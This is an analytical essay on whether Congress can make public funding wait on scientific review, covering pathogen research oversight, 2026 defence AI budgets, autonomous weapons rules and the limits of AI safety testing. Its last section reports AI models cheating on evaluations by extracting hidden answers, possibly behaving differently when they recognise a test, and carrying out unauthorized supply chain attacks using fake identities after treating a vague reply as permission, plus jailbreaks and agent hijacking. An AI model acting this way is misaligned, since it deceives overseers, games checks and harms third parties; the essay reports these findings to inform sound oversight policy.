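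Because the board would be part of the government, it could hold a veto that Congress probably could not give to the National Academies or GAO. It might still face constitutional challenges. Only the director would need Senate confirmation, yet the whole board would make decisions that no higher official could reverse. The Supreme Court objected to a similar arrangement for patent judges in 2021, and it has also been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal.

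The bill covers two overlapping kinds of work. One is any experiment that "may enhance the transmissibility or virulence" of a high-consequence pathogen, a category that includes Ebola, plague, the SARS family of coronaviruses and most influenza A viruses other than ordinary seasonal strains. The other is research on such a pathogen that could be misused with little or no modification, for example by making it resistant to treatment. The board could add pathogens by majority vote.

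Applicants would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether their project was high-risk, and the agency would check the answer. If a project unexpectedly became high-risk, the researchers would have 24 hours to pause it and five days to notify the agency. Requiring a pause is sensible for experiments because nobody can be certain beforehand what a modified virus will do.

Supporters of independent review, including the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, argue that an agency that wants research done should not also judge whether it is too dangerous. Congress accepted that argument about nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. The small number of referrals under the 2017 framework offers some support for the argument.

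Many microbiologists worry that such a law would cover too much ordinary work. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024) classified even the collection and surveillance of potential pandemic pathogens as high-risk, so testing wild birds for flu could have required the board's permission. The House version dropped that category, but "may enhance" is still a low threshold. Growing a bird flu virus in the laboratory to prepare a vaccine can change how well it spreads, so that work might also need permission, and the delay would matter most during an outbreak.

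The board would also be small. Agencies would have to notify it 30 days before making any life sciences award, even a harmless one. NIH alone makes roughly 10,000 new research grants a year, while the board could hire at most 25 staff. None of them could be taking part in federally funded research, which prevents conflicts of interest but also excludes most working experts on these pathogens. The 2025 version treats a board member's own participation in high-risk research as a potential conflict, although the member could stay on if the conflict was manageable. The minority at Kalkar had complained that only the breeder's developers knew enough to judge it. A board without any such people would be independent of the researchers but would lack their expertise.

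A more basic flaw is that the ban on unapproved funding would start 180 days after the bill became law, but the board would have up to 270 days to begin its reviews. For up to three months, agencies might be unable to fund any high-risk research because nobody could yet approve it. The gap could be much longer if the President nominated no director or the Senate was slow to confirm one. An administration that disliked the research could stop it by leaving the board empty.

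### Research without a federal grant

An experiment that used no federal money needed no approval under the 2017 framework and would have needed none from the board proposed in the bill. In 2016 David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had bought by mail. Tonix, an American drug company that wanted a new smallpox vaccine, paid for the work, which cost about $100,000. Horsepox is not known to threaten people, but the same method could help someone rebuild smallpox.

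It can also be hard to tell whose money paid for an experiment. In 2022 researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the Covid-19 virus, and the resulting virus killed eight of the ten mice they infected. The university said it had not needed to consult NIH because NIH grants had not directly paid for the experiments, though they had helped pay to develop some of the tools. NIH said it should have been told and began an inquiry. A laboratory with several funders can often charge its most controversial experiment to the funder with the least demanding conditions.

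The House bill addresses privately funded research only through disclosure. An applicant for federal money that proposes high-risk research, or already works with a pathogen or toxin on the government's list of select agents, would have to disclose who funds all its active research. The board could then ask questions, but it could not veto the privately funded work. A laboratory that never applied for a federal grant would not have to disclose anything.

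A government can use its grants to regulate research it does not fund. A federal policy of September 2014 required institutions that received any federal money for life sciences to review certain experiments on 15 dangerous agents, even when the experiments had other funding. A university with hundreds of NIH grants will follow such a rule because it could lose them. A company funded by investors has no grants to lose, and neither do most frontier AI developers. The 2025 executive order directed officials to devise a strategy for overseeing research that receives no federal funding and to propose legislation where the government lacked the necessary powers.

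Some of those powers already exist. Anyone in the United States who possesses a select agent must register with the government, accept inspections and get advance approval for certain experiments, whoever funds the work. Violations can be crimes. The mainland restriction on live foot-and-mouth virus works similarly, so a private company in Kansas would need the Agriculture Secretary's permission just as the federal laboratory does. Florida went further in 2023 with a statewide ban on research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens.

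The select agent rules apply to the pathogen instead of the grant, so a laboratory cannot avoid them by changing funders. But they cover only listed pathogens, and a newly discovered or newly built virus may not be on the list. Congress could give the proposed board power over privately funded work by requiring a licence for the experiments. The board would then need inspectors and penalties, because it could not rely on an agency to withhold money from that work.

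## What public money reaches in AI, 2023–2026

Most developers of frontier AI models rely on investors and paying customers, so Congress has little funding to withhold from them. Congress does fund AI purchases for the armed forces and civilian departments, and it could withhold that money until a scientific review is complete. No enacted federal law appears to impose such a condition.

### Mostly briefings and reports

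On 3 February 2026 Congress finished a five-bill spending package for fiscal 2026 that covered the Pentagon, the Treasury, the health and education departments and several others. None of the main AI provisions summarized by the law firm Akin (Mondaq, 2026) withholds money. Nearly all of them are committee direction, because they appear in the package's explanatory statement, not in the act.

The act requires one independent study, but no AI funding depends on it. GAO has 18 months to assess wearable medical devices, including what AI could add to them.

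The proposals for fiscal 2027 go somewhat further. The House passed its defence authorization bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. The bill would create a programme for reporting failures and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version in June, but a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July with 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

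Sorted by what the money waits for, the main provisions look like this:

| Type | Provision | Status | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Communications regulator on AI-generated robocalls, within 60 days | Committee direction, fiscal 2026 | Nothing |
| Briefing | Pentagon on using AI to detect biological threats | Senate authorization bill | Nothing |
| Report | Treasury on AI in sanctions and money-laundering work, within 270 days | Committee direction, fiscal 2026 | Nothing |
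| Parallel review | GAO on wearable medical devices | Law, fiscal 2026 | Nothing |
| Delivery condition | Report on how the Pentagon buys software | Senate authorization bill, section 802 | Officials' travel money |
| Delivery condition | Report on common test instruments for unmanned vessels | Senate authorization bill, section 216 | Money for some test equipment |
| Finding condition | None known for AI | – | – |

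The two delivery conditions only touch on AI. The title of section 802 of *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) mentions revisions as well as a report, so delivering the report alone may not release the travel money. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds many of these travel restrictions in the Senate bill. They are an easy way to get an overdue report finished, since an official who wants to fly to a conference has a personal reason to finish it, but the software purchases go ahead in the meantime.

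The Senate Armed Services Committee uses stricter conditions outside AI. According to the committee's summary, its bill would forbid any cut in American forces in Korea until the Defense Secretary certifies that the cut is in the national interest, and would require an independent assessment of the risks. On AI, the summary mentions briefings, strategies, security standards and a review process for autonomous weapons, but no funding that must wait for a finding.

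In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft defence appropriations bill. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, mentions no review that AI or drone money has to wait for. Section 8127 of the draft limits spending on contracts awarded without competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Competition may produce a better or cheaper system, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the winning system is safe.

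None of these fiscal 2027 provisions was law at the start of December 2026. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that a temporary spending law was due to expire on 11 December and that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the authorization and appropriations bills together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to use the authorization bill to limit exports of AI chips to China. Those limits would regulate sellers without holding back any public money.

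### From $225 million to $55 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. It received $225 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration requested about $55 billion for fiscal 2027, roughly 244 times as much. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who chairs a Senate defence subcommittee, gave both figures at a hearing on 19 May, according to The Cipher Brief.

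Congress could control money for armed autonomous drones much as it controls money for nuclear warheads. An American company has few lawful customers for these drones other than the U.S. government and the foreign governments it approves. If Congress withheld the money until somebody had tested the drones, many of them would not get built.

But the administration asked for most of the money through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some tax and spending measures by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes a $350 billion reconciliation request that included $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

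A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, so the minority party cannot trade its votes for a funding condition, as it can in ordinary appropriations. Senators can also challenge provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which might include a detailed testing requirement. Reconciliation money can last for several years, which gives the appropriations committees fewer chances to add a condition later.

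Appropriators in both parties had their own reason to dislike the request, because it moved defence spending out of their yearly bills. The House Appropriations Committee called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it.

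By mid-November the reconciliation package had not advanced, and the Senate draft included an additional $3 billion for the Group, spread across the armed services. That is about 13 times its fiscal 2026 budget but only 5 or 6 per cent of the request. Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicted that this would complicate all the unfinished defence bills. If the Group ends up with $3 billion instead of $55 billion, the cause will be a dispute about budget procedure and the size of the Pentagon's budget, not a review of the weapons.

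### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon already reviews some autonomous weapons under its own Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which it updated in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need two approvals from senior officials:

1. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the proposal. They check, among other things, that its design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
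2. Before the armed forces field the weapon, a similar group reviews it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. By then the developers must have shown that it works in realistic tests and that operators understand it.

The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The directive also exempts several kinds of weapon, including some systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. A drone that steers itself to a target an operator has chosen usually counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. The Group could spend a lot of money on highly automated drones that these officials need not approve.

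This resembles a finding condition, except that no funding depends on it. The approval comes at a sensible point, before fielding, but the people who give it belong to the department seeking the weapon, and that department can rewrite the directive at any time. Congress has so far mainly asked for information. A law of December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and a law passed a year later requires annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

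The Senate's fiscal 2027 authorization bill would write the review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Operators would have to be able to supervise, interrupt and take manual control of each system, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not use AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

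The bill would also give the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who assesses weapons independently of the programmes that buy them, the job of checking that the systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The administration's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. With too few testers, the review could become a formality or, if the Pentagon took it seriously, leave systems waiting a long time for approval.

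Congress has long applied a stronger rule to the biggest weapons programmes. The Pentagon may not go beyond limited initial production until the test director has reported on realistic tests and the defence committees have received the report. The rule works like a delivery condition. Cheap drones can fall outside it because the Pentagon may buy them through many small contracts or faster purchasing routes that do not count as major programmes.

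### Guardrails and speed

Supporters of guardrails want Congress to set the limits while the weapons are still new. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026) urged lawmakers to put robust protections for safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations into the authorization bill. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals in Congress still left important gaps in the protection of civilians. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have stopped the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the Senate text does not. The Senate text also leaves the meaning of "appropriate" human judgement partly open, although its requirements for supervision and manual control narrow it.

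Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued for moving faster at Ernst's hearing. He said China was copying American AI models and the United States was only six to twelve months ahead. The Navy wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz. A planned space-based interceptor might have to destroy a missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys. He thought the Pentagon should revise its policy on autonomy more often as threats and technology changed.

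Michael's examples are strong but unusually favourable to autonomy. Mines and missiles are military objects, and a slow human decision could make the interceptor useless. A drone searching for soldiers in a town has to tell them from civilians, and its operator may well have more than 90 seconds. The directive already has looser rules for some urgent defensive systems, so a law could do the same without exempting every drone.

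Testing need not cause a long delay either, at least for cheap weapons. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 per drone, losing one on each of 3,000 test flights would cost $15 million, less than 0.03 per cent of $55 billion. If no drone attacked the wrong target, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate under the test conditions was below 1 in 1,000. The result would be less reassuring once an enemy changed its camouflage or jammed the drone's sensors, so testers would have to repeat some of the work, much as Customs kept finding new faults in its cargo portals.

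Ernst had told Michael that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely" needed updating, though they may have wanted different changes. A department that controls its own directive can loosen it to keep pace with its purchases. Putting the review into law would limit that freedom, but it would also make mistakes in the rules harder to correct. The Senate committee evidently considered caution and speed compatible, because the same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

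Other senators introduced bills in June. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026) concerns human judgement in the use of force, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it. Both bills would regulate how weapons are built and used. A funding condition could strengthen these rules, because an official could dispute the meaning of "appropriate" but would still have no money to sign the contract.

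### A dollar in nine hundred

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These were among the largest known federal deals with frontier developers, but they now look small next to the companies' other income, which has grown very fast.

OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the companies' first-quarter results.

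> One agreement against OpenAI's 2025 revenue: $0.2 billion ÷ $20 billion = 1 per cent
>
> One agreement against Anthropic's 2026 revenue: $0.2 billion ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.3 per cent
>
> All four agreements against the four firms' capital spending: $0.8 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.11 per cent

The last ratio is about one dollar of federal contracts for every $906 of private investment. The comparison with the larger public sums is less lopsided:

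| Public money | Amount ($ billion) | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2026 | 0.225 | 0.03% |
| Four Pentagon agreements with developers, maximum | 0.8 | 0.11% |
| Addition for the Group in the Senate draft | 3 | 0.4% |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure, requested | 46 | 6.3% |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, requested for fiscal 2027 | 55 | 7.6% |

These figures are only a rough guide to bargaining power. They mix revenue with investment and maximum values with actual budgets, and the money for drones would go mostly to drone makers. The government also buys AI through companies such as Palantir, whose August 2025 agreement lets the Army spend up to $10 billion over ten years. Even with $1 billion a year added for Palantir, its contracts and the developers' would together equal about a quarter of one per cent of the four firms' planned spending.

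The civilian departments have even less to withhold. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar for the first year, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The companies presumably expect these deals to bring them customers and influence, but Congress would gain little leverage by threatening to withhold such small payments.

In 2026 the Pentagon tested its leverage over AI developers by pressing them to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Michael told Ernst's subcommittee that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and told the armed services to stop using its models. According to The Cipher Brief, news reports soon afterwards said the White House had overruled the Pentagon on a contract with the National Security Agency. The revised contract dropped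 the "any lawful use" wording and restricted the processing of data about Americans.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a company that depended on it for most of its income would have found that much harder. The dispute also shows that a seller's terms can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's contracts bar the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, a company can change its terms or lose the contract to a competitor with looser ones.

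Small government purchases can sometimes change a whole market. In 1964 Congress ordered the General Services Administration, which buys the government's cars, to set safety standards for them. The government bought only a small fraction of American cars, but manufacturers began to fit some of the required equipment to all their cars, partly because it was simpler than building two versions. AI developers can more easily maintain separate versions. Anthropic and OpenAI already offer special products for government, so a safety feature that Congress paid for might never reach the public model.

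### Laboratories, grants, land and power

The national laboratories give Congress direct control over some very large computers. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans for a machine with 100,000 Nvidia processors at Argonne, near Chicago. Congress could forbid the laboratory to train or run a model on it until reviewers had reported on the risks, and the laboratory could not move the work to a private investor's machine without giving up the project. The same condition would hardly affect a leading developer, which already owns or rents its computers. The laboratories' expertise may be more useful than their computers. Specialists at NNSA have tested Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, which outside testers could not easily do without access to secret information.

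Federal research grants reach many university scientists but pay for little frontier AI development. Chip makers have depended more on public money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor factories, and companies that accepted a grant had to agree not to expand advanced production in China significantly for ten years. Like the 2014 rules for universities that studied dangerous pathogens, that condition covered work the grant did not pay for, but most frontier AI developers do not need such a grant.

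AI developers need electricity and places to build. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for large AI data centres. Companies that built there would have had to evaluate the national security implications of models developed on the sites. That requirement came closer to a safety condition on frontier AI than anything Congress has attached to its purchases, though the companies would have done the evaluations themselves. President Trump revoked the order that July. His Energy Department then chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as sites for data centres.

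The Senate authorization bill would require the Pentagon to draw up a plan for private data centres on military bases. A lease could last for decades, giving the government influence over the tenant for much longer than a software purchase would. But a developer that disliked the lease conditions could build on private land, so they would bind only developers that saved enough time or money by using the federal site to accept them.

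Congress might also be able to impose conditions through federal electricity sellers. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, supplies power for xAI's data centre in Memphis. It funds itself from electricity sales rather than appropriations, so a freeze on appropriated money would not affect it. Congress would have to change the law on whom the authority may serve.

Tax breaks reach much more private investment than contracts do, because companies deduct the cost of their equipment. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to make tax benefits for data centres depend on efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress could try the same method for safety. The tax agency would then need somebody to judge whether a model was safe, or at least whether the company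 had done the required tests.

Even if Congress used all these powers, most uses of frontier AI would lie outside them. A company can train a model with its investors' money and release it to the public without asking the government for anything. It can also use the model internally, for example to help build its successor, before anyone outside has seen it. A Chinese laboratory can develop a model and publish it for anyone to download without an American appropriation. In these cases Congress would have to regulate developers directly or rely on their cooperation, as the government did in 2026 with voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency.

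### Broadband money and state AI laws

The most prominent attempt to put a funding condition on AI aimed to reduce regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Reconciliation bills must concern the budget, so in the Senate Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to federal money for broadband. States would have had to suspend their AI rules to get the money.

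The federal broadband programme had $42.45 billion, or nearly $850 million a state if split equally among the fifty states. Cruz later limited the condition to $500 million of new money, about $10 million a state. A large state could easily have given that up to keep its AI laws. Critics argued that the wording might still put the older grants at risk, which would have made refusal far more expensive. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

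President Trump revived the idea by executive order that December. He told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allowed, their share of the broadband money left over after the networks were paid for. He also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

Neither version called for a scientific finding about whether the state laws made AI safer or more dangerous. The order left the judgement to officials who already opposed many of those laws. The order may also be weaker in court than Cruz's clause would have been. The Supreme Court has held that Congress must make the conditions on grants to states clear, and the 2021 law that created the broadband programme did not mention AI regulation.

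## Whether tests can show that an AI model is safe to deploy

Suppose Congress barred a department from buying a frontier AI model until an official, advised by independent scientists, found it safe to deploy. The scientists would have to define "safe" in terms they could test. They would probably ask what the model can do, how often it misbehaves, and whether its safeguards hold in the setting where people will use it.

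A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A model that can break into a company's network may almost never try to, and a model that behaves well with ordinary customers may still help a criminal who gets around its safeguards. Much of the public evidence from 2026 concerns two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September.

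### What the model can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

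Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but METR (2026) also gave results for two other ways of scoring it:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
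| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks.

All three treatments are defensible. A model that cheats has not done the task, but Sol might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. For a reviewer worried about hacking, finding a flaw in the test is evidence of hacking skill. If a law had barred models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have passed under METR's usual treatment and failed under the other two.

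METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. That was a reasonable expert judgement, but the time-horizon test did not establish it.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by ARC Prize, is a set of small, unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. For the lower score, ARC Prize used the same minimal software for every company's models, and Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward. For the higher score, Astra could use features OpenAI had designed for it, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed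 long conversations.

OpenAI had encountered the same problem with Sol in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

The common software is better for comparing companies, and the special features are closer to what a paying customer gets. A reviewer looking for dangerous abilities should use the set-up that gets the most out of the model, since an attacker would too. But it is easy to confuse results from different set-ups. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two were not tested in the same way. A legal limit on a test score would therefore have to specify the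 software. It would also have to specify the amount of computing allowed, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that raising its usual caps on computing changed the capability it measured.

### Faulty questions

The test itself may be faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 problems taken from real software, and automatic tests check each fix. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that 59.4 per cent had serious faults, such as tests that required a function name missing from the instructions.

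That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, so an excellent programmer might have scored no more than about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent. Some of their success was also suspect, because every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from its training data, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

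OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. Some tasks' automatic tests rejected correct programs and others accepted incomplete ones, so no simple adjustment can correct the old scores.

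OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The company uses test results when deciding whether to release models, so a faulty test could mislead it as well as an outside reviewer.

### Proving that a model can't

Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

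Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that it completed, and that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, did so on all 12 of its runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that the newer model would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Sol failed every time, so if AISI had tested only Sol, Zero Energy would have looked safe from AI models in general.

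Real networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that could make an attack harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the network for intruders, one of the Windows protections was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. But better software around the models, a larger budget or help from a human expert could have improved their results, and AISI presented the results as a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

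### Thirty thousand clean trials

To estimate how often a model misbehaves, testers can give it many tasks and count the failures. Suppose they find none. If the model fails at a true rate of p per task, its chance of getting through n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

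> e^(−pn) = 0.05
>
> pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials. The total rises to about 47,000 trials if one fails and about 63,000 if two fail.

A model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks has a 5 per cent chance of completing the 30,000-trial test without a failure. If a developer tested 20 such models, it could expect about one to pass and could submit only that one. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried.

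Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, a model that handles ten million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day. This may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy emails but not if they are attacks on other people's computers.

The trials are affordable. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At those rates, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take about 19 days if a tester ran 1,000 at a time. The Pentagon could cover the cost with about 2.5% of one of its $200 million agreements.

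Making the trials independent is harder. A tester might run 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, those 30,000 runs give no more information than 300, and the upper bound is 1 in 100.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose the testers leave out long jobs with internet access, which make up 1 per cent of the department's work, and the model misbehaves in 5 per cent of them. The model could pass every trial and still fail in 5 of every 10,000 real jobs, five times the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment found a more extreme version of this problem in missile defence software, which nobody could test in the conditions in which it would be used. A department can at least sample its own work, though its staff may find new uses for the model after the tests.

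Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Running more of the same tests wouldn't solve this, because a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could pass them all. METR has warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A clean record could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at deception.

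### Two tests, opposite rankings

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to act as its developers intend. Part of the evidence in OpenAI's safety overview is a simulation of the company's internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra, about 1 in 1,600, and 73 flags for Sol.

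AISI ranked the models the other way round when it tested how often they would carry out unauthorized supply chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

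Both rankings could be right. OpenAI simulated its own coding work, which may seldom offer an opportunity for this kind of attack. AISI used earlier incidents to create situations in which a model might misbehave, and it switched off the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed local systems. AISI's main reservation was that Astra might have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

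So a reviewer can't take 29.2 per cent as the rate at which Astra attacks software suppliers in ordinary use, or 1 in 1,600 as its failure rate on a security job with vague instructions. To combine such figures, the reviewer would need to know how often each situation arises in the department that wants the model. In Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

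### Safeguards where people use them

The 3/n rule is of little use against an attacker, who looks for failures and repeats them. Suppose a safeguard stops all but 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. Someone who automates 20,000 varied attempts has about an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and can then share the wording that worked.

Measuring how much work it takes to defeat the safeguard is more informative. AISI's experts bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested for a December 2025 report. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A reviewer could require that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak in, say, 200 hours. Such a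 result would go out of date, though. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A test of the model alone can also miss weaknesses in the product built around it. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security holes that it at first thought attackers couldn't use, then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer remotely and pose as the user on other websites.

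A department would therefore need to test the version it planned to install, with the department's own tools, permissions and data. These tests would not be enough for a model that anyone can download, because users can retrain it. AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for downloadable protein models, but that further training might undo it.

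### The case for a narrower finding

Governments approve cars and medicines without proof that they will never hurt anyone. A supporter of finding conditions could reasonably ask governments to treat AI the same way, by requiring a finding about a particular model used for a particular purpose under stated limits.

Evaluators can compare a new model with the system it would replace, without deciding whether it is safe in every respect. In 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models for two threats, automated AI research and models that copy themselves beyond human control. METR assumed that OpenAI had made no important changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world.

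Comparisons work especially well for common mistakes. Suppose a benefits office gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong and hopes an AI model will halve the rate. A trial with about 2,300 decisions made each way would have a good chance of detecting the difference. Rare disasters may not occur under either system during the trial, so the comparison shows little about them. Small increases in risk can also add up from one model to the next. If each new model were 20 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth successor would be about six times as risky as the original, even though a reviewer might have approved each model.

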